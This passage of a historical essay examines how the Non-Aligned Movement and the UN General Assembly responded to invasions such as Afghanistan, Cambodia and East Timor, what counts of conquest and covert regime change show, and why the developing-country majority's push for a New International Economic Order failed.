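Atal Bihari Vajpayee, an opposition leader who later became prime minister, pointed out that the NAM text made withdrawal the basis of a settlement, while the Indian government's answer put the settlement first and an "eventual" withdrawal later. The minister accused him of splitting hairs. But the order made a large difference to the Afghans, because if a settlement had to come first, Soviet troops could stay for as long as the talks failed.

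NAM's text was weaker largely because NAM made decisions by consensus. In the Assembly, 55 non-aligned governments could outvote nine, but in New Delhi they could adopt only what Cuba, Vietnam and the government the Soviet Union had installed in Kabul would tolerate.

Even so, the FCO, Britain's foreign ministry, considered the meeting a serious setback for the movement's pro-Soviet minority. In a confidential briefing, it credited the Islamic members, the ASEAN states, and Yugoslavia and other critics of the invasion with getting the movement to issue a critical text while Cuba was chairing it. That seems a fair reading, since a year earlier Cuba had wanted the subject left out. At a meeting in New York that September, the ministers repeated their call for foreign troops to leave, as a speaker reminded the UN General Assembly in its next debate on Afghanistan.

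At NAM's next summit, in New Delhi in March 1983, members used nearly the same words and endorsed the UN secretary-general's indirect talks on Afghanistan. Those talks produced the Geneva accords of April 1988, under which Soviet troops left by February 1989.

### The empty chair in Havana

In Cambodia, the non-intervention rule protected a government that few people wanted to defend. The Khmer Rouge had ruled the country since 1975 under the name Democratic Kampuchea. Between 1.5 million and 2 million people died under them from execution, starvation or overwork. They also raided Vietnamese villages across the border. Vietnam invaded in December 1978, captured Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979 and installed a government called the People's Republic of Kampuchea. Most Cambodians were probably glad to be rid of the Khmer Rouge, but the new government depended on a foreign army.

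Cambodia and Vietnam were both NAM members, so the Havana summit in September 1979 had to decide who could take Cambodia's seat. The Khmer Rouge's *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Democratic Kampuchea* (1979) called the dispute "a turning point" for the movement. The summit's decision records that some members wanted to seat the government Vietnam had installed, some wanted to keep Democratic Kampuchea, and some wanted to seat neither. The conference referred the question to the Coordinating Bureau, and neither side could claim the seat until the members decided. The seat stayed empty for the rest of the decade.

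In the same declaration, the heads of government reaffirmed the "non-recognition of situations brought about by the threat or use of force". Applied strictly, this principle would have barred them from seating the new government. But it did not oblige them to seat the Khmer Rouge, so leaving the seat empty was consistent with it.

The disagreement continued when ministers met in New Delhi in 1981. According to *Ministers wrangle* (The Press, 1981), Vietnam wanted no mention of Cambodia, while its non-communist neighbours wanted the conference to condemn Vietnam. Romulo had the UN circulate the text they agreed on ASEAN's behalf (*Letter dated 25 February 1981 from the Minister for Foreign Affairs*, 1981). The ministers called for a political solution providing for "the withdrawal of all forces", without saying whose. In 1983 the summit changed this to "all foreign forces", which excluded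 the Cambodian factions' forces but still did not name Vietnam.

### The Assembly's answer

On 21 September 1979, less than two weeks after the Havana summit, the UN General Assembly accepted Democratic Kampuchea's delegation as Cambodia's representatives by 71 votes to 35, with 34 abstentions. India and several other governments had wanted to leave the seat empty, as NAM had done, but failed to persuade the majority. In November the Assembly called for all foreign forces to withdraw from Cambodia, and it repeated the call with growing majorities every year until 1989.

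The ASEAN governments, which led the campaign, argued that seating the new government would lead every strong neighbour to believe it could invade, install a friendly government and get it a UN seat. Singapore, a small island between two much larger countries, had good reason to worry about this. Many of the states that voted for Democratic Kampuchea added that accepting a delegation did not mean approving of its government. Britain, for instance, stopped recognising the Khmer Rouge government in December 1979 but kept voting for its delegation.

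Their critics answered that the Assembly was letting mass murderers speak for the survivors. Without the seat, the government in Phnom Penh could not get UN development aid, although it ruled most of the country. The Khmer Rouge used their diplomatic standing to stay in the negotiations over Cambodia's future.

In 1982 the Khmer Rouge formed a coalition with two non-communist groups, one led by Prince Norodom Sihanouk, the former head of state. The coalition kept the name Democratic Kampuchea, and the UN General Assembly let it keep Cambodia's seat, this time by 90 votes to 29, with 26 abstentions. Vietnam's allies then stopped forcing a vote on the seat, and the government Vietnam had installed never obtained it. In October 1991 the Cambodian factions signed a peace agreement that led to UN-run elections in 1993.

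NAM's solution seems better than the Assembly's. Leaving Cambodia's seat empty would also have denied recognition to the government Vietnam installed, without honouring the Khmer Rouge. The ASEAN governments could object that an empty seat treated the invaded government and the installed one alike, and that Vietnam might have accepted it as a first step towards seating its own side. Those objections were reasonable in 1979, but NAM kept the seat empty for twelve years without going on to recognise the installed government.

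### What the votes achieved

The invaders that left quickly had got what they wanted. India withdrew its troops from Bangladesh in March 1972, three months after Pakistan's surrender, and American combat troops left Grenada once a friendly government was in place. The Soviet Union stayed in Afghanistan for nine years, although the vote against it rose to 116–23–12 in 1981 (UN General Assembly, *The situation in Afghanistan and its implications for international peace and security*, 1981). History's *United Nations vote "deplores" Soviet intervention in Afghanistan* concludes that the first resolution had no direct impact on Soviet actions. The later ones probably had none either.

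Condemnation did make some occupations harder to sustain. Japan and most Western governments cut off aid to Vietnam, which became dependent on Soviet money and had to leave Cambodia when that money began to run out. In Afghanistan, the votes made it easier for Pakistan to shelter the guerrillas openly and for the United States and Saudi Arabia to arm them, because these governments could say they were helping a victim of aggression. But the guerrillas put far more pressure on the Soviet army than any resolution did, and Washington would probably have armed them anyway.

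The Assembly sometimes recognized a government that an invader had installed. Although Soviet troops had put Karmal's government in power, its diplomats kept Afghanistan's UN seat, partly because no rival government existed to claim it. The Khmer Rouge, by contrast, already had a delegation in New York that could claim Cambodia's seat when Vietnam invaded.

East Timor is the clearest example of how a vote can preserve an invaded territory's claim to self-determination. Indonesia invaded in December 1975, nine days after a Timorese party had declared independence from Portugal, and annexed the territory the following July. The UN General Assembly continued to list it as a territory that had not yet exercised self-determination. Australia was almost alone in formally recognising the annexation.

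Support for the Timorese weakened as Indonesia lobbied other members. By 1982 the vote was only 50 to 46 in their favour, with 50 abstentions, and the Assembly then stopped voting on the question and left it to the secretary-general. But Indonesia never got the Assembly to declare the matter closed. After the Suharto government fell in 1998, its successor agreed to a UN-run ballot, and in August 1999 more than 78 per cent of voters voted against staying in Indonesia. By then the war and the famine it caused had killed at least 100,000 people.

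### Did the bloc judge everyone by the same rule?

Western governments often complained that non-aligned states excused Soviet actions they would have condemned if the United States had taken them. In a paper written before the Havana summit, the CIA found that the movement's statements were mostly anti-Western and attributed this to resentment of colonial rule and continuing economic dependence. NAM also criticised the Soviet Union over the arms race and its meagre aid to poor countries, but less loudly.

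The complaint is mostly fair when applied to NAM's declarations. Crisis Magazine's *The non-aligned movement goes on* counted ten or twelve places naming the United States in the 1983 summit's texts, which criticised the Soviet Union only by implication. The political declaration, which the United Nations circulated, condemned American policy in the Middle East by name. A few pages later, it discussed Afghanistan without naming the Soviet Union as the invader.

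There are some innocent explanations, but none accounts for why a movement founded to keep its members free of great-power control could not name the power occupying one of them. Most African members regarded South Africa as the main threat, most Arab members were concerned with Israel, and the United States supported Israel and had long resisted strong sanctions against South Africa. The drafters also sometimes spared the United States. In March 1981 a member of the Indian Parliament (1981) complained that the final New Delhi text had dropped the draft's mention of Diego Garcia, where the United States had its base.

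The record in the Assembly is more even. The votes on Afghanistan and Grenada are the closest comparison, because in each case a superpower invaded a small non-aligned country and claimed that someone with authority there had invited it. The Assembly deplored both invasions, and 74 per cent of voting states supported the resolution on Afghanistan and 75 per cent the one on Grenada. Neither resolution named the invader, although the Monitor had predicted that the Assembly would name the United States in a similar situation. The Panama resolution did name the United States, and it received much less support.

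Individual governments were less consistent than these totals suggest. India abstained on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan but voted against the United States over Grenada. Britain, West Germany and Canada condemned the Soviet invasion but abstained on the American one. The Soviet Union voted to deplore the invasion of Grenada while its own troops were fighting in Afghanistan. Double standards were common on all sides, but they partly offset each other in the vote totals.

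The bloc also condemned some of its own members. In 1971 most non-aligned governments voted for the ceasefire and withdrawal that India opposed.

Many of these governments had restless minorities of their own and feared a precedent for neighbours helping provinces to secede. They gave much less weight to the Pakistani army's killing of Bengali civilians, which had driven millions of refugees into India. The Assembly named Indonesia when it deplored the invasion of East Timor, although Indonesia had hosted the Bandung conference.

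Goa is harder to reconcile with East Timor. In both cases, a large non-aligned neighbour seized a Portuguese territory by force without first holding a free vote among the inhabitants. India's defenders argued that Goa was part of India and that Portugal's presence there was a continuing aggression. The main difference was that India took Goa from a colonial power, whereas Indonesia took East Timor from a local party that had already declared independence. That distinction fits the majority's view that a colony was never a domestic matter, but the Goans still had no say.

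The responses to the invasions of Uganda and Cambodia are the hardest to reconcile. Tanzania invaded Uganda and Vietnam invaded Cambodia within a few months of each other. Both invaders had been attacked first, and both overthrew a government responsible for mass killing. Uganda's new government took its UN seat without a contest, while the Assembly refused to seat Cambodia's for more than a decade. Vietnam kept a much larger army in place for much longer, and its alliance with the Soviet Union alarmed China and ASEAN. But the length of its occupation doesn't explain why the Assembly seated the Khmer Rouge in September 1979, when Tanzanian troops were also still in Uganda. Idi Amin, Uganda's deposed ruler, had few allies left to campaign for him apart from Libya, which had sent soldiers to help him. At an African summit in Monrovia in July 1979, Sudan and Nigeria criticised Tanzania's invasion,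 but the other governments let the matter drop.

Six months later, Tanzania voted to deplore the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. Its ambassador, Salim Ahmed Salim, was presiding over the Assembly, and Tanzanian troops were still in Uganda.

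## Did conquest and intervention become rarer?

Resolutions seldom made an invading army withdraw, but they may still have mattered if invasions became rarer. Political scientists have counted conquests and interventions to try to find out. Since 1945, states have almost stopped annexing whole states, but they have kept taking small pieces of land, and the great powers have kept trying to choose other countries' governments, often in secret.

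Annexing a whole state, taking part of its territory and replacing its government are different harms, as Tanisha Fazal (2022) shows in *The Return of Conquest?* with the example of Ukraine. If Russia annexed the whole country, a UN member would disappear. If it kept only Crimea and two eastern regions, Ukraine would survive with less land. If it replaced President Volodymyr Zelensky with a puppet, it would do Ukrainians grave harm without breaking the rule against conquest, because the borders would not change. A principle of non-intervention is supposed to prevent all three, but it has worked better against some than others.

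### States that disappeared

Fazal defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as it has today. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently, as Korea did when Japan annexed it. Roughly half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later became states again.

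An earlier study, *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004), used event history analysis, a statistical method for identifying what makes something last longer or end sooner. It found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Buffer states, which lay between two rivals, were most at risk because each rival feared the other would take them first. Survival depended only weakly on a state's power, so even before 1945 a weak state with peaceful neighbours could be safer than a stronger one in a dangerous location.

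Fazal counts annexations, peaceful mergers and some occupations as state deaths. The occupations include those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States claimed no land in either country.

Dividing the number of state deaths by the number of states that could have died shows how much safer the average state became. An illustrative list for 1946 to 2025 might include four violent deaths: South Vietnam in 1975, Kuwait in 1990, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. It might also include four mergers, in which Syria joined Egypt in 1958, Zanzibar joined Tanganyika in 1964, and East Germany and South Yemen joined their neighbours in 1990. That makes eight deaths in eighty years, or one every ten years. The list is not Fazal's own, and the numbers of states are rounded.

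| | 1816–1945 | 1946–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | One every 3 years | One every 10 years |
| Average number of states | About 65 | About 150 |
| Chance that a given state dies in a given year | 1 in 195 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Chance that it dies within 50 years | About 23% | About 3% |

After 1945, the number of state deaths per year fell by 70 per cent, and the risk to each state fell by 87 per cent. At the earlier risk, about one of the UN's 193 current members would disappear every year. The result does not depend much on which cases are counted, because even with twice as many state deaths after 1945, the risk would be only about a quarter of what it was before.

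The lists of states are a bigger problem. For the years before 1920, the list that most political scientists use includes a country only if Britain and France kept diplomatic missions there. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never opened missions in them, and Fazal notes that invasion often followed this slight. Counts based on this list therefore leave out many of the conquests that created the colonial empires, which makes the nineteenth century look safer than it was.

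A list of recognised states can also miss takeovers since 1945, because most governments did not recognise Tibet, Western Sahara or East Timor as independent states when larger neighbours took control of them. The rule against conquest protected UN members much better than it protected peoples who did not yet have a seat.

### Land taken piece by piece

Mark Zacher's *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) examined wars over territory from 1648 to 2000. About 80 per cent of these wars ended with land changing hands in the three centuries up to 1945, compared with about 30 per cent after 1945. Zacher argued that in this respect states had come to value borders more, in reply to other scholars of the time who wrote that trade and globalisation had made borders less important.

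Because Zacher counted wars, he could miss land that one state took from another without a war. Dan Altman, an American political scientist, collected attempts at conquest, including those that didn't lead to war. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he agrees that attempts to take entire states became rare, but finds that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. According to the New Books Network's page on Altman's *Taking Territory* (2026), his updated data contain 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024.

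Altman also found that the method of conquest had changed. Before 1945, a government that wanted land often started a war and tried to occupy a large area. Since then, governments have more often used what Altman calls a fait accompli, seizing a small area quickly and hoping that the owner would accept the loss to avoid a war. In early 1995, for example, the Philippines discovered that China had built structures on Mischief Reef, an uninhabited reef that both countries claimed. The Philippines protested but did not fight, and China still holds the reef. Argentina also hoped to avoid a war when it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, but Britain fought to retake them, and about 900 people were killed.

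The Economist used Altman's figures to report that violent bids for territory had fallen from roughly one a year to almost none, while Altman stresses that conquest persists. Both can be right, because some conquest attempts, like the one at Mischief Reef, need not involve violence. The number of states is also a less suitable divisor here, because decolonisation created many new borders, and neighbours need a border to have a territorial dispute. Dividing Altman's totals by the number of borders would probably make small seizures look somewhat less persistent.

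Even when a state succeeds in seizing territory, other governments may refuse to accept it. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney 2024) finds that wars are increasingly faits accomplis and that other states often do not recognise the results as legal. But a study summarised by the Jerusalem Center, an Israeli policy institute, found that the Security Council or the General Assembly condemned fewer than a third of the conquests since 1945, and that other states openly accepted conquests about as often as they condemned them. The institute has a stake in this question, because Israel still holds land that it captured in 1967. Still, the study's example of Vietnam is hard to dispute. The North's conquest of the South met little resistance at the UN, and the unified country became a member in 1977.

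The largest recent exception is Russia's claim to Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions. According to one standard dataset on wars cited by The Economist, the seizure of Crimea in 2014 was the first large conquest since the late 1970s. *Conquests Are Back* (Fazal, 2025) described the rule against conquest as crumbling, while the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged it highly resilient. They disagree partly because Fazal was worried about what other governments would try later if Russia got to keep the land, while Carnegie was looking at how many post-war borders most states accept now.

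### Governments changed from outside

Interference that doesn't change borders is much harder to count, because the government responsible usually tries to hide it. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) is the most thorough attempt to count American cases. It draws largely on declassified American records and includes operations meant to replace another country's leaders or political system, whether or not they succeeded.

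She found 70 attempts between 1947 and 1989, 64 covert and six overt. The covert attempts averaged about three every two years. In some, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) armed rebels or encouraged officers to stage a coup, and in others it paid for a political party's election campaign. The targets included Indonesia and Cuba, which both took part in the first Non-Aligned summit. A government that Washington supported came to power in 25 of the covert cases, or 39 per cent.

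Dov Levin counted the times either superpower interfered in another country's election. He included any deliberate attempt to help or hurt one side that involved significant expense or harm to the intervening country or the target. Public threats to cut off aid and secret payments to parties both qualify. The United States used both against the Communists in Italy in 1948.

Between 1946 and 2000, Levin found 117 such interventions in national elections, 81 of them by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. They occurred in about one in nine of the 937 competitive elections he examined, and roughly two thirds were covert. In a related study, he estimated that an intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by an average of about three percentage points, enough to decide a close election. Adding Levin's total to O'Rourke's would count some American operations twice.

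Not all of this interference would meet the coercion test from the Nicaragua case. Secretly paying for a party's posters affects a choice that belongs to the country, but it is not obvious whom it coerces. Threatening to end aid if voters choose a party the donor opposes looks more like coercion, yet the Court had not treated even an actual end to aid as a breach. The legal rule therefore did not clearly prohibit much of what weak states complained about.

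In their Military Intervention Project, Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft counted 392 open military interventions by the United States from 1776 to 2019. They included occasions when it threatened, displayed or used military force against another state, outside normal peacetime activity. Half of the interventions came after 1950, and more than a quarter after the Cold War.

Much of the apparent steep rise in these figures disappears when they are divided by the number of states. They imply at most about 2.5 interventions a year between 1950 and 1989, when there were on average about 125 states, and at least 3.3 a year between 1990 and 2019, when there were about 190. Both rates are roughly two a year for every hundred states. The total also combines invasions with naval displays and includes operations that the host government or the UN had approved, so it is a better measure of how often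 the United States used its armed forces abroad than of how often it broke the rule.

O'Rourke's and Levin's figures show that interference was common after 1945, but neither dataset covers earlier years, so they can't show whether it had become more or less common. The figures are probably too low, because some operations never became public and the Soviet archives are much less open than the American ones. That difference in access may explain part of the gap between Levin's totals for the two superpowers. Any apparent decline in recent decades is also hard to trust, because governments have not yet released most of the records.

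### Did interference take the place of annexation?

Judging by these counts together, strong states seem to have given up one method of controlling weak ones and kept the others. Leaders who would once have annexed a neighbour may have bribed its generals instead. Fazal cites work by the sociologist Ann Hironaka that gives some support to the idea that leaders replaced one method with another. Hironaka argues that governments unable to settle a dispute by taking land have instead intervened in civil wars in weak states, prolonging the fighting and weakening unstable governments. South Africa did this in Angola in the 1980s.

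But many governments that interfered had never wanted the land. The United States showed no wish to annex Guatemala in 1954 or Chile in the 1970s. Its occupation of Haiti, long before the UN existed, also left that country's borders unchanged. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, looks for restraints on conquest in nineteenth-century imperialism, where other scholars have tended to see none. In China, for instance, foreign powers acquired ports, railway concessions and their own courts, while leaving most of the country nominally under Chinese rule. Controlling a country without annexing it was already an old practice by 1945, so its survival after that needs less explanation than the decline of annexation.

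Safer borders also had drawbacks for the people inside them. The political scientist Boaz Atzili found that rulers of weak states no longer had to prepare against invasion. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) from 1965 to 1997, could concentrate on enriching himself, partly because he did not need a strong army to keep his territory.

### What legal writers would allow

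Kegley, Raymond and Hermann (1998), in *The Rise and Fall of the Nonintervention Norm*, measured support for the non-intervention rule itself. They scored 275 legal treatises written between 1815 and 1996 on a scale from one to five. A treatise scored one if it gave no support to military intervention, and higher the more conditions it listed under which a state could intervene. They then averaged the scores for each five-year period.

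Legal writers' acceptance of intervention rose and fell throughout the nineteenth century. It dropped sharply at the start of the twentieth and, apart from a brief rise between the wars, kept falling until the mid-1960s, when it began to climb again. Their opposition was therefore strongest at about the time the General Assembly adopted resolution 2131. That was also the middle of the period in which O'Rourke found 64 covert American operations.

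The later rise in tolerance suggests that the declarations of 1965 and 1970 did not settle whether intervention was acceptable, but the measure is rough. The sample averages only seven or eight treatises per five-year period, so a couple of unusual books could shift a period's result. The scale also does not distinguish a superpower's coup from a UN mission to stop a massacre, and Kegley and colleagues attribute much of the new tolerance to civil wars, atrocities and the promotion of democracy. A writer who accepted a UN-approved operation in Somalia might still have condemned the overthrow of Guatemala's government as strongly as anyone did in 1965.

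Kegley and colleagues also observed that wars between states had declined while military interventions had "continued unabated". This agrees with the other counts but does not explain why so many of the interventions were secret.

### Did secrecy mean that the rule had force?

In June 1948 the US National Security Council authorised covert operations and required officials to plan them so that, if discovered, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". A government has less reason to deny doing something it thinks it is entitled to do. Michael Poznansky develops this argument in *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020), which attributes much of the secrecy around regime change to the non-intervention rule. The book argues that American leaders acted openly when they could claim a legal justification and covertly when they could not.

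Several cases fit this argument. The United States sent Marines openly into Haiti in 1915, before it had accepted non-intervention in a treaty. In 1954, six years after signing the OAS Charter, it used a secret operation against Guatemala. In 1983 it invaded Grenada openly, but could cite a request from neighbouring Caribbean states. The argument is weaker because a determined government can usually find some legal justification. The United States offered one for invading Panama in 1989, but it convinced few other governments.

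States may also hide interventions for reasons unrelated to the rule against them. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that great powers hide their involvement to stop a local war from growing. Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions in the Korean War. American officials knew but kept quiet, because they did not want public pressure to retaliate against the Soviet Union. If Moscow's secrecy had only served to hide a breach of the law, the Americans would have had good reason to expose it.

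Fear of a wider war explains less about Guatemala, which had no Soviet troops and no alliance with Moscow. An open invasion was more likely to anger the rest of Latin America, whose governments had spent decades getting the United States to renounce intervention. If the United States acted secretly mainly for that reason, the rule against intervention had some force, because it gave other governments a recognised ground for complaint, but it did not keep Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, in office.

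The effect of exposure is a better test. In the spring of 1958 the CIA was supplying aircraft and pilots to rebels in Indonesia. President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters on 30 April that American policy was "careful neutrality", and suggested that any Americans involved were soldiers of fortune. On 18 May the Indonesians shot down an American pilot, Allen Pope, who was carrying papers that linked him to the US armed forces. The United States soon ended the air operation. The rebels were already losing, so exposure was not the only reason, but exposure made continuing much more embarrassing.

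Keeping an operation deniable also limited what the intervener could do. In April 1961 President John Kennedy cancelled an air strike during the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, partly to conceal the American role, and the invasion failed within three days. O'Rourke found that covert attempts succeeded less often than overt ones, although six overt cases are too few for a reliable comparison. Even a failed covert operation could do great damage, because a foreign power can arm rebels for years without either side winning, while an invasion may be over in weeks.

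By the 1980s, exposing a covert intervention seemed to matter less. Congress publicly debated funding for the Nicaraguan contras and newspapers reported where the weapons were going, yet officials still called the operation covert. Once the United States could no longer deny its role, it had to defend that role in legal terms, but it kept funding the contras even after the International Court of Justice had rejected its defence.

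## Why did the same majority fail to win economic change?

The governments that wrote non-intervention into UN declarations also tried to change the world economy through the UN General Assembly in the same years. Their main economic text received 120 votes, eleven more than resolution 2131. Yet by the mid-1980s their economic programme had collapsed, and many of these governments were cutting food subsidies to satisfy the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency.

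The developing countries had a majority of the votes but produced little of the world's output. Schlesinger (1995), in *North vs. South*, attributes 83 per cent of world output in the mid-1960s to 28 industrial countries and 11 per cent to 75 developing countries.

### Who owns what is under the ground?

In April 1952 Chile, whose largest copper mines belonged to American companies, proposed to the UN Commission on Human Rights that self-determination include "permanent sovereignty" over a people's natural wealth. The United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources* traces the idea through ten years of committee work. On 14 December 1962 the General Assembly adopted the principle as resolution 1803, with only two votes against.

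*United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803 (XVII)* (1963) allows a state to nationalise foreign property in the national interest. The state must pay the owner "appropriate compensation" under both its own law and international law, and it must honour investment agreements that it freely signed. The United States voted in favour because it took "appropriate" to mean prompt and full payment, but many of the other supporters did not read it that way. Governments that disagreed about what the word required could therefore vote for the same text, much as they did with "coerce" in resolution 2131.

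Chile showed how wide the disagreement was. In 1971 President Salvador Allende's government nationalised the copper mines, deducted what it considered past excess profits from the owners' compensation, and concluded that it owed the owners of the largest mines nothing.

### From Algiers to a new economic order

The Non-Aligned Movement took up the cause at its Algiers summit of 5–9 September 1973. The host, President Houari Boumédiène, had taken control of French oil companies in Algeria two years earlier. The leaders gave "unreserved support" to nationalisation as an expression of sovereignty. The Chilean army overthrew Allende two days after the summit ended.

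A month later, Arab oil producers cut supplies during their war with Israel. By January 1974 the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) had roughly quadrupled the price of oil. Rich governments wanted talks about energy. Boumédiène instead asked for a special session of the General Assembly on all raw materials. On 1 May 1974 the Assembly adopted a declaration and a programme of action for a New International Economic Order. Mahiou notes in *La Declaration concernant l'instauration d'un nouvel ordre economique international* that it is hard to establish who coined the phrase.

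The demands included better terms of trade, more aid and lower tariffs in rich countries, according to the STEPS Centre, a British research institute. Terms of trade are the prices of a country's exports compared with the prices of its imports. If coffee prices stay the same while tractor prices double, a coffee-exporting country has to export twice as much coffee to buy each tractor.

The Assembly adopted both texts without a vote, as it had adopted resolution 2625 in 1970. But this time the United States and others immediately put their objections on record. Before the session ended, a delegate from one of the newer states complained to the Assembly about the "many regrettable reservations". Those reservations made it much harder to argue later that the rich countries had agreed.

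### The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties

President Luis Echeverría of Mexico wanted something closer to law. At his suggestion, a group of forty governments spent 1973 and the first half of 1974 drafting a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States. In December the Assembly's economic committee voted on it piece by piece, at the request of the United States. The committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States* (1974), gives the results:

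| Provision | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|
| Non-intervention as a principle of economic relations | 130–0–0 |
| More aid and other finance for developing countries | 131–0–0 |
| Tariff preferences for developing countries | 131–0–0 |
| Seabed as the common heritage of mankind | 113–0–17 |
| Control of transnational companies | 119–4–6 |
| Nationalisation and compensation | 104–16–6 |

The rich countries opposed the articles that would have constrained them. They tried to delete a duty to adjust export prices to import prices, a ban on retaliation against producers' groups such as OPEC, and a claim that colonial powers owed restitution. The majority defeated all three attempts. The rich countries did not vote against more aid, because that article only asked them to "endeavour" to provide it.

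The sharpest dispute was over nationalisation. Under the final text of the UN General Assembly's *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States*, a state that nationalises property "should" pay appropriate compensation, taking into account the circumstances it considers relevant, and its own courts settle any dispute. Chile's deductions would easily have met that standard. Canada's delegate objected that the clause allowed a government to confiscate property and did not mention international law.

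The Charter also dealt with economic coercion. Mexico's first draft returned to the 1965 wording, which banned coercion to subordinate a state's sovereign rights "or" to secure advantages from it. Western governments asked for "and", as in the 1970 declaration. Mexico dropped the words about advantages, and the Western governments withdrew their amendment. Read strictly, Mexico's compromise was narrower than the 1965 ban but wider than the 1970 one, because a victim no longer had to show that the other state also sought an advantage. No state voted against the compromise, and 11 abstained. But it did not define coercion, and it did not help Nicaragua against the American embargo a decade later.

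In another concession, Mexico removed the draft's description of the Charter as a first step in codifying the law. This hurt the sponsors more than it may have seemed to at the time. When an arbitrator later treated the Charter as a proposal and not as law, they had already given up their claim that it codified anything.

France asked for nine more months of negotiation but lost the vote by 81 to 20, with 15 abstentions. On 12 December the Assembly adopted the Charter by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *2315th Plenary Meeting* (1974) records that Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany voted against it. Canada, France, Italy and Japan were among those that abstained.

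Some supporters of the Charter did not intend to use the rights they had voted for. Thailand's delegate explained that his government had never nationalised foreign property and that Thai law protected approved investors from nationalisation. He had voted in favour to avoid obstructing other developing countries. Brazil supported the Charter but opposed an article that required states to consult one another about shared resources, because it did not want Argentina to have a say over dams on rivers that flowed from Brazil into Argentina. Brazil called this requirement an intolerable limit on sovereignty, and rich countries had roughly the same objection to the rest of the Charter.

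China's delegate predicted that the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States would "still be only a text on paper" after the Assembly adopted it. A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Implementation of the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States* (1975) passed by 114 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, but the countries with most of the money still had not agreed to the Charter.

### What oil could and could not buy

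Oil gave the majority the bargaining power it had lacked. Poor countries that imported oil suffered badly from the price rise, but few of their governments publicly broke with OPEC. Some received aid from it, and many briefly hoped to copy it. Copper exporters cut their shipments in 1974 and 1975, but the price fell anyway because demand was weak. It also fell because many copper users could switch to scrap or aluminium, while motorists and power stations had no such substitute for oil.

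For a while the rich countries were willing to talk. *International Economic Cooperation* (Ramcharan, 1975) reports that the negotiations at another special session that September were tough but conciliatory, and that the Assembly agreed unanimously on a programme of further work. From December 1975 to June 1977, eight rich participants and nineteen developing countries met in Paris. The rich countries wanted secure oil supplies. The developing countries wanted debt relief and steadier prices for their exports, and they got a promise of $1 billion in aid.

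The commodity fund was a typical case. UN trade officials proposed a $6 billion fund to buy goods such as copper and sugar when prices fell and sell them when prices rose. In 1980 governments agreed on $400 million for this purpose, and the agreement took effect only in 1989. By then the tin producers' stockpile, which had operated for decades, had gone bankrupt.

In October 1981 twenty-two leaders met at Cancún in Mexico to revive the talks. The G77 wanted "global negotiations" under the General Assembly that would cover money, trade, energy and aid together. President Reagan would not let the Assembly override the IMF and the World Bank, where votes depend mainly on how much a country pays in and the United States had about a fifth of them. The developing countries were trying to move decisions about money to a forum where they had the majority, and the countries that supplied the money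 refused. The leaders left without agreeing to start the global negotiations, which never opened.

### Debtors bargained one at a time

The oil boom had also left many developing countries in debt. Oil exporters deposited much of their new income in Western banks, which lent it to governments such as Mexico's and Brazil's, often at interest rates that moved with the market. On a debt of $50 billion, each extra percentage point of interest adds $500 million a year. American interest rates rose steeply after 1979, commodity prices fell, and in August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not make its debt payments.

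The banks negotiated through joint committees, with the IMF setting conditions for new loans, while each debtor negotiated separately. Eleven Latin American governments met at Cartagena in Colombia in June 1984 and asked for easier terms, but they never jointly refused to pay. A joint refusal might have bankrupted several large American banks. But each government knew that the creditors would reward it for staying out, and Mexico got a generous rescheduling that September. A government risked very little by voting with the bloc in New York, whereas joining a debt strike could have cut off its trade credit within days.

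Foreign investment divided the bloc in the same way. Countries that had fought for the right to set their own compensation later signed treaties giving it up. The American lawyer Andrew Guzman argued in 1998 that they did this because each could attract investors away from the others by guaranteeing full compensation, even though developing countries gained as a group by refusing to. Governments had signed fewer than 400 bilateral investment treaties by the end of the 1980s, and more than 1,800 by the end of the 1990s. Most of these treaties allow an investor to take a government to international arbitration, which the bloc had tried to make optional through the Charter.

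After the debt crisis, most G77 governments argued for debt relief and exceptions to world trade rules, and no longer expected to replace those rules. In the 2020s, the Assembly was still passing resolutions that called for a new international economic order.

### A better bargain at sea

The law of the sea produced both a lasting economic gain for the majority and a clear defeat, in a single treaty.

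In 1967 Arvid Pardo of Malta, who had refused to vote for resolution 2131 two years earlier, proposed that the deep seabed belong to all mankind. Engineers expected companies to mine it for nickel and other metals. Latin American governments had been claiming fishing rights up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and Ecuador and Peru had seized American tuna boats to enforce them. A UN conference dealt with both issues together from 1973 to 1982.

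The coastal states got their 200-mile zones, in which they control fishing and drilling. In return, the naval powers got a right of passage for their ships and submarines through straits such as Gibraltar and Malacca. The zones were worth a great deal to some poor countries, such as Kiribati, a Pacific island state that now earns most of its public revenue from fishing licences. But rich countries with long coastlines gained at least as much, and landlocked countries such as Bolivia and Chad gained almost nothing. The United States proclaimed its own zone in March 1983, although it had voted against the treaty.

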